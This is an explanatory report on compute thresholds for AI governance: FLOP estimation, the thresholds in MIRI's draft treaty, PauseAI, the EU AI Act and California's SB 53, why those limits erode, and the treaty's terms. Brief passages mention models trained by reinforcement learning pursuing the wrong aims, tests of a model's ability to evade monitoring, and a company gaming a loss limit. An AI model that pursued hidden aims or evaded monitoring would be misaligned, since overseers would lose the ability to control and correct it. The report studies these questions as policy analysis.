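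The third reason is that models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. When a company doesn't publish a model's training compute, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI training, sometimes estimates it from the model's scores on standard tests. Epoch AI checked this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They could not have been that close if compute and ability were unrelated. But the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model trained with 4.6 times its compute, so a regulator looking only at compute would have badly underestimated its ability. Epoch AI also had to leave out less efficient models when fitting the relationship between compute and scores, because better methods get more ability from the same compute.

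### Six operations per parameter per token

The usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A token is a word or part of a word.

The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. To make its prediction, the network multiplies a number by the parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. The training program then works backward from the error. It uses about two operations to calculate how changing the parameter would have changed the error, and about two more to pass the error back to the previous layer of the network.

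The formula leaves out some computation, such as comparing each token with the others in a passage. According to *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions from training, the true multiplier is usually between 5 and 8.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

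which matches Epoch AI's figure. With a multiplier of 5 the total would be 3.2 × 10²⁵, and with 8 it would be 5.1 × 10²⁵. Any of these is above a line at 10²⁵ and below one at 10²⁶, so for this model the uncertainty doesn't matter. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, Meta would have had to stop after about 0.4 trillion tokens, less than 3% of the text it used.

Many newer models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these, N should be the number of *active* parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025). The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the European Union's threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP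 and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

A second method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and their utilisation, meaning the share of that speed they reached. Utilisation is rarely 100% because chips spend time waiting for data. The EU's guidance allows either method, and *Thomson* (2026), a project that continues the training of frontier models, used the first to check the second. It estimates that its larger model took 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the chips had run at top speed throughout, the total would have been 7.1 × 10²³. An inspector could calculate a similar upper limit for a run knowing only which chips a company used and for how long.

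Both methods require a decision about which work to count. The formula covers processing the training text, but companies also train models by having them attempt a task many times and learn from the successful attempts. Generating each token of an attempt takes about two further operations per parameter, which 6ND leaves out. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* defines training compute to include preparing the data and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). If another AI system produced some of the data, its compute counts as well, unless a person has significantly changed the material. A small model trained on a very large model's answers could therefore count as a very large model. This closes a loophole, but developers would have to know where all their training text came from.

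### Bans, licences and paperwork

The table compares the main thresholds with Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The figures for ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Proposal or law | Threshold | What happens above it | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²² FLOP | Approval in advance and monitoring | Above |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | 38 times the limit |
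| PauseAI, October 2024 | 10²⁵ FLOP, 10¹² parameters, or expected capability beyond GPT-4 | Ban unless safety can be guaranteed | 3.8 times the FLOP limit |
| Sanders and Casar bill | 10²⁵ FLOP | Temporary pause, then a federal charter | 3.8 times the limit |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | Reports to a regulator | Above |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban | 4% of the limit |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence | Above |
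| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban | 4% of the limit |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Extra safety duties | Above |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and reporting duties | 38% of the threshold |

The two laws at the bottom of the table allow anyone to train a model of any size. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk" and requires its developer to address dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission could keep a dangerous model off the European market,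 but not just because its training compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer above its threshold to publish information about a new model before releasing it and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risks. The 10²⁶ figure had appeared earlier in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report runs of that size to the government. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* identifies this as the first compute threshold in force. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

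Campaigners sometimes cite these laws as precedents. The laws show that governments are willing to put a FLOP threshold into law, but they are weaker evidence that governments would accept a ban. For a developer in Europe, crossing 10²⁵ FLOP means more safety work and paperwork, while under the Sanders-Casar bill it could mean prison. Supporters of a pause don't always make clear whether they want a threshold to trigger extra scrutiny or a ban. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible "initial ceiling" that would trigger "higher scrutiny". But when Koopmanschap, one of those colleagues, compared proposals with Barten a year later, they listed it as a ban.

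PauseAI's other two triggers cover models that the FLOP limit would miss. Suppose a company builds a mixture-of-experts model with slightly more than 10¹² parameters, of which 30 billion are active, and trains it on 15 trillion tokens. The run takes only 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the model still exceeds PauseAI's parameter limit. The trigger for expected capability could cover a smaller model that uses unusually good methods. However, officials would have to predict what a model will be able to do, which the compute threshold was meant to avoid.

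Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* also limit computing speed. Aguirre's ban starts at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and a system running just below that speed would need about 116 days to reach his limit of 10²⁷ total FLOP. *A Narrow Path* caps speed at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so reaching the same total would take more than three years. If a speed limit and a total limit both applied to a training run, the speed limit would constrain companies first, because they don't want to wait that long for a model.

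### Could sixteen chips reach the limit?

MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep AI chips outside monitored buildings in groups no larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). One way to test the 10²⁴ limit is to calculate how long a group that size would take to reach it.

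An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second if it uses 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that is faster to calculate with. At 50% utilisation, it manages 10¹⁵. Sixteen of them together perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 6.25 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 723 days. MIRI gives 730. With 16-bit numbers, which roughly halve the speed, and 40% utilisation, the run would take about five years. MIRI points out that even two years would be unprecedented for a training run, and that someone might notice in that time.

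The lower threshold, 10²² FLOP, is much easier to cross. The same 16 chips would reach it in about a week, so their owner could do a run that needs approval without using a monitored building. MIRI concedes that so few chips probably can't be monitored reliably. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty would therefore depend partly on people declaring their own runs.

### Why MIRI wants such a low limit

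MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is below the compute used to train many models that it considers safe. It estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Training at the limit costs around a million dollars, which plenty of companies and universities could afford.

MIRI mainly argues that nobody knows how much compute it takes to build a superintelligence. Researchers can predict fairly well how more compute will improve a model's ability to guess the next token, but they can't use that to predict when a model will be able to take over AI research. Their predictions also assume that training methods and data stay the same. MIRI compares this to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, when it makes sense to brake hard. It admits that even its own limit is a gamble, because 10²⁴ FLOP might be enough to build a superintelligence.

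When it set the limit, MIRI also thought the best models might be only a couple of years from doing AI research on their own. It expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into force, and better methods to make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP more productive by then. MIRI acknowledges that a low limit would deprive the world of useful AI and make inspectors' work harder, because a thousand chips are much less noticeable than a hundred thousand. It chose not to lower the monitoring threshold further, partly to keep hobbyists from breaking the rules by accident.

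An obvious political objection is that MIRI's limit is far below what regulators consider the frontier. It is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Governments normally ban fewer things than they regulate, but MIRI would ban training runs too small to trigger either law's extra duties, such as California's safety report. A negotiator could reasonably ask why those runs should be illegal everywhere.

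MIRI can reply that existing laws set thresholds to pick out models that deserve attention today, while a treaty has to prevent a superintelligence that someone might build years later with better methods. Legislators also had to choose numbers they could get passed, so those numbers are poor evidence about what is safe. That is a good answer to the comparison, but it doesn't show that 10²⁴ is the right number.

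A harder objection is that the limit could be at least ten times higher if the treaty's restrictions on research into better methods worked. A new run of 10²⁵ FLOP should then produce nothing more dangerous than the models people already use. The largest training run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, and it did not cause a catastrophe. MIRI's lower limit makes sense mainly as a safeguard against research that continues in secret. How low the limit needs to be depends on how well governments can police AI research, which nobody has tried to do.

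### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI's published list, which goes up to mid-2025, includes 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train and another 22 that might have. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Counting Grok 4 as well brings the number of models above 10²⁶ to three.

The number of models above these thresholds is almost certainly much higher by now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 in its more extreme scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030. For the lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold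 a looming test* reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer a major undertaking for the largest companies. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could complete more than 20 runs in a month, each using about twice 10²⁵ FLOP.

These counts are rough because most leading companies keep their totals secret. Epoch AI considers its most confident estimates accurate within a factor of 3 and its speculative ones within a factor of 30. Inflection-2.5, a 2024 chatbot model, shows how much this uncertainty can matter near a threshold. Its developer said it had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which comes to 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is right. Epoch AI instead estimated 10²⁵ FLOP, because the model performed better than an earlier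 model of that size. Such estimates are good enough for research, but a court deciding whether a company broke the law would need the company's own records.

The next table shows what a cap at each threshold would prevent. The chip counts are based on 10¹⁵ useful operations a second from each H100, as in the example above.

| Cap | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Models that nobody could train again |
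|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 130 | DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120B and everything larger |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 1,300 | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and everything larger |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 13,000 | Grok-3, Grok 4 and probably Claude Opus 4 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 130,000 | None with a public estimate |

The last row may be out of date. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest runs passed 10²⁷ FLOP around the end of that year. Aguirre's cap, which was higher than any known run when he proposed it, would then rule out repeating the training of some current models.

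MIRI's treaty would explicitly let people keep using models from before the agreement, however much compute was used to train them. Owners could also train them further, up to 10²³ FLOP. Thomson's larger model took more than four times that much compute, so it would have broken the limit if inspectors had counted it as further training of an existing model. Aguirre's speed limit would also apply to old models, but a model would need around 100,000 H100s working on a single answer to reach it.

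Exempting existing models would make a cap much easier for the public to accept. It would also protect companies that already have a frontier model from new competitors, and give developers a reason to finish their largest training runs before the treaty came into force.

The more serious problem is what existing models can do without further training. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty to stop training before anyone builds a system that can do much of AI research. If such a system already existed, they write, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. AI companies believe they could be close to building one, so negotiators may have to settle what existing models can do before they agree on a FLOP threshold.

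## Why compute thresholds become outdated, and the proposed repairs

A FLOP threshold is useful only while training compute remains a fair guide to what a model can do. Training compute has become a worse guide because researchers keep finding better training methods, companies train models further with reinforcement learning, models do more computation for each answer, and developers train small models on the output of large ones.

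### Better training methods

Algorithmic progress means getting the same ability from less compute, for instance because a new network design learns more from each passage of text. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. They take that rate from a 2024 study of hundreds of language models.

Suppose they are right and a treaty sets its limit at 10²⁵ FLOP. After three years, a training run of that size would produce a model as capable as one that took 27 times as much compute at the start (3 × 3 × 3), or 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Claude Opus 4, one of the strongest models of 2025. To hold models to the original level of capability, the treaty would have to lower its limit to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

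Newer estimates of the rate vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates compute to measured capabilities and finds that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of four to eight each year. The result depends on the assumed gain in capability from extra compute, and one of the 95% confidence intervals runs from 1 to 10, where a factor of 1 means no progress.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) dispute how widely such rates apply. According to the 2024 study, methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed the main improvements of that period from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Even with estimates for the ones they couldn't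 test, the total at small scale was under 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year.

Much of the remaining progress seems to depend on scale. The team found that the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less compute than an older design called the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, the team estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

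A cap on compute would stop the growth in scale that made those gains so large. Gundlach and colleagues expect it could also slow the discovery of new methods, because some methods look unimpressive until somebody tries them in a large training run. But their models had at most 29 million parameters, so their results for large models are extrapolations.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this effect is small in the rates that AI companies observe, because they probably compare each model with one from only a few months or a year earlier. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP with the previous year's methods, a 3.3-fold gain. If the company had kept to the previous year's budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. Over three years, a fixed cap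 would loosen 16-fold at the lower rate and 37-fold at the higher one. Davidson is less sure of this than the example suggests, since two weeks earlier, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), he allowed that progress might be much slower if companies couldn't increase training compute.

The next table applies the different rates to a fixed limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | What the limit permits after three years, in today's terms | Limit that would keep today's standard |
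|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 9.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 4-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, low estimate | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| 8-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, high estimate | 5.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.0 × 10²² |

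### The acceleration of 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed this record for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

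This doesn't mean that algorithmic progress is seven times as fast, because larger training runs also reduce loss, and a plot of loss against release dates can't separate their effect from that of better methods. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then combined larger runs with two years of stored-up research. If so, part of the acceleration is catching up, and the average since late 2022 is a better guide. That average is roughly 0.05 a year, about double the old rate. The sample of code was also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. A treaty based on the steeper slope would rely on nine months of data from one company.

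### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successful attempts at a task, can add a lot of ability for little compute. Suppose a company uses 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain a model with 100 billion active parameters. Generating attempts and learning from them takes about 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, so a trillion tokens of attempts would add only 8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 8% of the pretraining compute.

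OpenAI's models show how much ability the later training can add. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage at all. Kaplan compared several models on a scale of overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a later reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

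Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining loss. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Each earlier GPT model was about 100 times larger than the one before. If GPT-5 had continued that trend, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but it used less than its predecessor. An inspector who tracked only pretraining compute would have seen OpenAI use less of it while its models improved.

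Reasoning models also do more computation when people use them. They write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a company can have them try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. A limit on training compute does not cover this extra computation. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. By that estimate, a reasoning model trained at a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would perform like a conventional model trained with 10²⁶. Ordinary algorithmic progress, at threefold a year, would take about two years to produce the same gain.

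The gain from longer answers is hard to forecast because models differ in how well they use the extra computation. METR suggested in December that this might explain why OpenAI's loss record shows a sharp break in trend while two broader capability indices don't, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This is only a hypothesis, but in April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

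### Small models trained on large ones

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a large model's answers. The smaller model benefits from the large model's training without repeating it.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, to improve a model with 32 billion parameters. It trained the model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger model R1. The smaller model solved 73% of the problems on a difficult American school mathematics contest. When DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on the same starting model instead, the resulting model solved 47%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, the distillation took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than a sixth of the compute at which MIRI's treaty would require approval for a new training run.

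A single success isn't enough to estimate a yearly rate, and the general estimates don't help much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models because its calculation relates a model's ability to the compute used in its own final training run.

### Lowering the limit every year

The obvious repair is to lower the limit on a schedule, but nobody knows how fast it should fall. If a treaty lowered its limit threefold a year while the compute needed for a given capability fell eightfold a year, the limit would be 19 times too loose after three years. If the compute needed fell only 1.5-fold a year, the limit would be 8 times too strict after three years.

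A falling limit also brings more people under the rules each year. Scher and colleagues note that the smallest group of chips that inspectors must monitor would shrink at the same rate as the compute needed to reach a given capability. Their treaty starts with groups of more than 16 H100s. If that number fell threefold each year, it would be about five after one year and less than one after three, so inspectors would have to monitor individual chips.

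Regulators could adjust the limit when new evidence came in, as the technical body under MIRI's treaty could. They would not have to commit to a rate in advance, but a company planning a data center would not know how large a training run it could legally do there.

### Counting more of the compute

Aguirre would count all the compute in a model's history, including the compute used for any AI system that wrote its training data. DeepSeek's smaller model originally took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and R1, which wrote the data for its distillation, took about 4 × 10²⁴. The total, about 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is far more than the distillation alone used but still under a limit of 10²⁵.

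The rule would have more effect when the large model is far above the limit, but it could then be too strict. If a simple spelling checker were trained on a frontier model's corrections, the rule would count all of the frontier model's compute toward the checker's total.

A separate limit on later training would address reinforcement learning more directly. MIRI's allowance of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model would cover about 12 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each for a model with 100 billion active parameters. DeepSeek's distillation would have used about 1.5% of the allowance. A much lower limit would catch more of this training, but it would also affect hospitals and small firms that adapt models to their own needs. Inspectors would also have to distinguish generating attempts from ordinary use, since both involve running the model.

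Kaplan gives another reason to limit later training if governments limit pretraining. Companies would otherwise put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong aims. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks during reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

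Computation at the time of use is the hardest kind to limit without affecting ordinary customers. Aguirre's cap on computing speed would apply to it, but the cap is far too high to restrict ordinary use. A cap low enough to have an effect would also restrict the long calculations that scientists want from AI.

### Limiting results instead of compute

Pachocki suggests that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. A loss-based limit would account for better pretraining methods, because a company that achieved a lower loss with the same compute would reach the limit sooner.

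A limit on pre-training loss wouldn't account for reinforcement learning. By Kaplan's figures, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that later training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They also show how a company could cheat. A model built never to write the letter Z would get an infinitely bad score on any test text containing one, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on loss as a start, preferably together with limits on algorithmic progress.

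A trigger based on tested capabilities comes closest to measuring what campaigners worry about. Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Such tests would catch a distilled or unusually efficient model regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

But tests can find a dangerous ability only after a model has it. A company can test a model at intervals during training, but the model may become dangerous between tests, and further tools or longer answers can make it more capable after its release. A company that wants its model to pass also has a reason not to look very hard for dangerous abilities. Testers would therefore need enough access and time to bring out a model's full abilities, which would make this repair slow and expensive. It would work better alongside a compute threshold,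 which regulators could use to decide which training runs to test from the start.

### Restricting research and chips

PauseAI's proposal includes a "Long term policy" for when training a potentially superintelligent model becomes cheap, and perhaps even possible on consumer hardware. Governments would consider limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms and of methods that get more out of existing models. PauseAI suggests they could enforce this the way they enforce bans on illegal pornography. They would also consider limiting improvements in chip design, in lithography (the process of printing circuits onto chips), and in new technologies such as quantum computers and photonic chips, which compute with light.

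The comparison with pornography is not very convincing, because a moderator can usually recognise an illegal image, but a new training method may look like ordinary mathematics. A ban on publication also wouldn't stop the company that invented the method from using it. The ban would mainly keep the method from competitors, so the leading companies might gain most from it.

MIRI's treaty would restrict the research itself. Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limiting only compute would let AI keep improving through better algorithms. They also worry that another invention like the Transformer, which cut the compute needed by an estimated 7.2-fold, or about two years of average progress at once, might come with little warning. An approach other than deep learning, the method behind all current frontier models, might need far less compute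 still.

They think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors could check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. The small number of skilled people is a weaker safeguard now than when they wrote, because AI systems do part of the research. A few people with a large supply of chips can do work that used to take a whole department.

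The value of chip limits depends on how fast methods improve. If a good home graphics card does 10¹⁴ useful operations (FLOP) a second, it would do about 3 × 10²¹ in a year, roughly a three-thousandth of 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues put Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, at 32-fold a decade, or about 1.4-fold a year. The table estimates when a year of training on one home card could match the results of training with 10²⁵ FLOP today, ignoring the card's limited memory.

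| What governments stop | If methods improve 3-fold a year | If methods improve 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 years | 11 years |
| Improvements in chips | 7 years | 20 years |
| Improvements in methods | 23 years | 23 years |

Freezing chip performance would gain less than two years if methods improve threefold a year, and nine years at the slower rate. Governments could enforce such a freeze more easily than a ban on research, because so few companies make advanced chips. But weather forecasters, drug researchers and video game players want better chips too, and a freeze wouldn't affect the chips people already own.

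### Would governments have to police homes and laboratories?

Together, these measures would give governments a say over what scientists may publish and, if the measures failed, perhaps over what people run on their own computers. Many people who accept inspections of a few large data centers would object to that. Controlling home computers would also be hard, because a graphics card in a bedroom uses about as much electricity as a small heater, and hundreds of millions of computers could run a published training program.

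Scher and colleagues agree that governments shouldn't monitor home computers, and doubt that governments could. They want to restrict research now so that home computers never become dangerous enough to need monitoring. They hope the restrictions can be narrow, and they would explicitly permit work on specific applications such as self-driving cars.

They concede that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and chips. But they consider the present course more dangerous, because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence that obeyed its makers. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. These precedents show that such powers can exist in a democracy, but they are less reassuring about how far the powers might spread, because machine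 learning is part of ordinary work in most sciences, whereas nuclear secrecy affects a small profession. The argument is persuasive only to people who already think superintelligence is close and likely to go badly.

### How much time a threshold buys

Even without these repairs, a compute threshold can delay a dangerous model. The length of the delay depends on how far the limit is below the dangerous level and how fast the required compute falls. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP today and governments enforce a limit of 10²⁵. Methods would have to become 100 times more efficient before anyone could build the model legally. That would take about six years if efficiency grew 2.1-fold a year, a little over four at threefold, and just over two at eightfold. Another improvement as large as the one from reasoning models would halve the delay.

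Nobody can calculate the whole delay in advance because the dangerous level is unknown, but the delay added by a stricter limit is easier to estimate. Lowering the limit tenfold, for example from 10²⁵ to MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP, would add about three years at 2.1-fold a year, two at threefold and one at eightfold.

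## What the draft treaties would forbid and allow

Besides setting a compute threshold, treaty drafters have to decide what people may do with existing models and chips, which research has to stop, who can change the rules and when the treaty ends. The two most detailed plans differ greatly on these questions. MIRI would stop the development of more capable general AI until people know how to make superintelligence safe, which might take decades. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, would let development continue under joint American and Chinese supervision until AI reached about the level of the best human experts.

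### How MIRI would control training

Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI in November 2025, countries would promise not to develop superintelligence or permit work that materially advances toward it. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so officials could usually prove a violation by showing how large the training run was, without applying that definition.

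A training run above the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP but below the ban at 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The government of the country concerned would first have to submit all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the compute. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

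This middle band covers fairly ordinary work. A Brazilian university would need permission from both the United States and China to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, because the training would use about 8 × 10²² FLOP. The draft lets inspectors from either country refuse permission or demand changes, and it doesn't limit their reasons.

The technical body could also make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe" by its director-general. The United States or China could veto any of these exceptions. Because so much is left to discretion, the treaty could turn out much looser or much stricter in practice than its numerical limits.

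### Existing models and chips

The treaty would leave existing models in use, partly because nobody could recall the ones whose parameters are free to download. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded its limit. A company could keep selling access to its chatbot as long as inspectors can tell what its chips are doing. Otherwise, the operator would have to switch the chips off until inspectors can.

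This permission now covers much more than it did in 2025, even though its wording has not changed, because a treaty signed today would also allow GPT-6 Astra and every other AI model already on sale.

Chips in groups above the 16-H100 limit would have to stay in monitored buildings. Each government would register their locations, types and serial numbers, update the register every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved them. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

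Owners would keep their property. A large data center could become a monitored site without moving, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a bigger site and use it over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Factories could keep making AI chips if monitors could track each chip, although the treaty's council could limit yearly production to prevent stockpiling.

The draft gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate all these chips. That is probably too short, since according to the appendix on locating chips, governments would take until the second year to register the smallest groups.

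### Limits on research

The treaty would restrict four kinds of research: better ways to train general AI, ways to train it that avoid monitored sites or the compute limits, better AI chip designs, and advances in making the chips. The technical body would sort this research into "controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "banned" research, which they must prevent. Countries could not fund, host, supervise, publish or teach banned research, so a graduate course on efficient training methods might become illegal.

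Research on particular applications would stay legal, but the line between it and banned research would be hard to police. A team that halves the cost of training a drug-discovery model may have found a method that works just as well for general models. The drafters foresee such accidental discoveries and want each country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing them.

They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. American courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech. The government dropped its best-known case, against *The Progressive* magazine in 1979, before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on AI research would raise the same question for far more people.

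### How the agreement starts and ends

Scher and colleagues sketch one possible route to the treaty in six stages. The American and Chinese leaders begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. The two governments then exchange yearly confidential lists of their most consequential AI systems and warn each other before large training runs. In the third stage they negotiate limits and test ways to check compliance, and in the fourth the treaty takes effect. The last two stages are for learning how to build superintelligence safely and then building it.

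Arms control has often developed in such steps, and the early ones require little of either side. But the treaty sets no dates for its stages, and its training limits don't apply until the fourth. Its drafters want to stop training before AI can do much of AI research, but if the first three stages took even three years, the limits would probably come too late.

The agreement has no end date. The paper suggests some conditions for lifting the restrictions: several years of success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. In the 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues present the agreement as one way to carry out the prohibition in FLI's 2025 statement. That statement also requires strong public buy-in, which is not among their suggested conditions.

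The treaty's council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, would decide whether to end the halt for everyone. Other countries could only recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years. Any country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them unusable.

### What MIRI's drafters concede

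Besides the loss of useful AI and the risk that governments abuse their new powers, Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer losses. The paper does not estimate the size of any of these harms, although the financial losses alone could be enormous.

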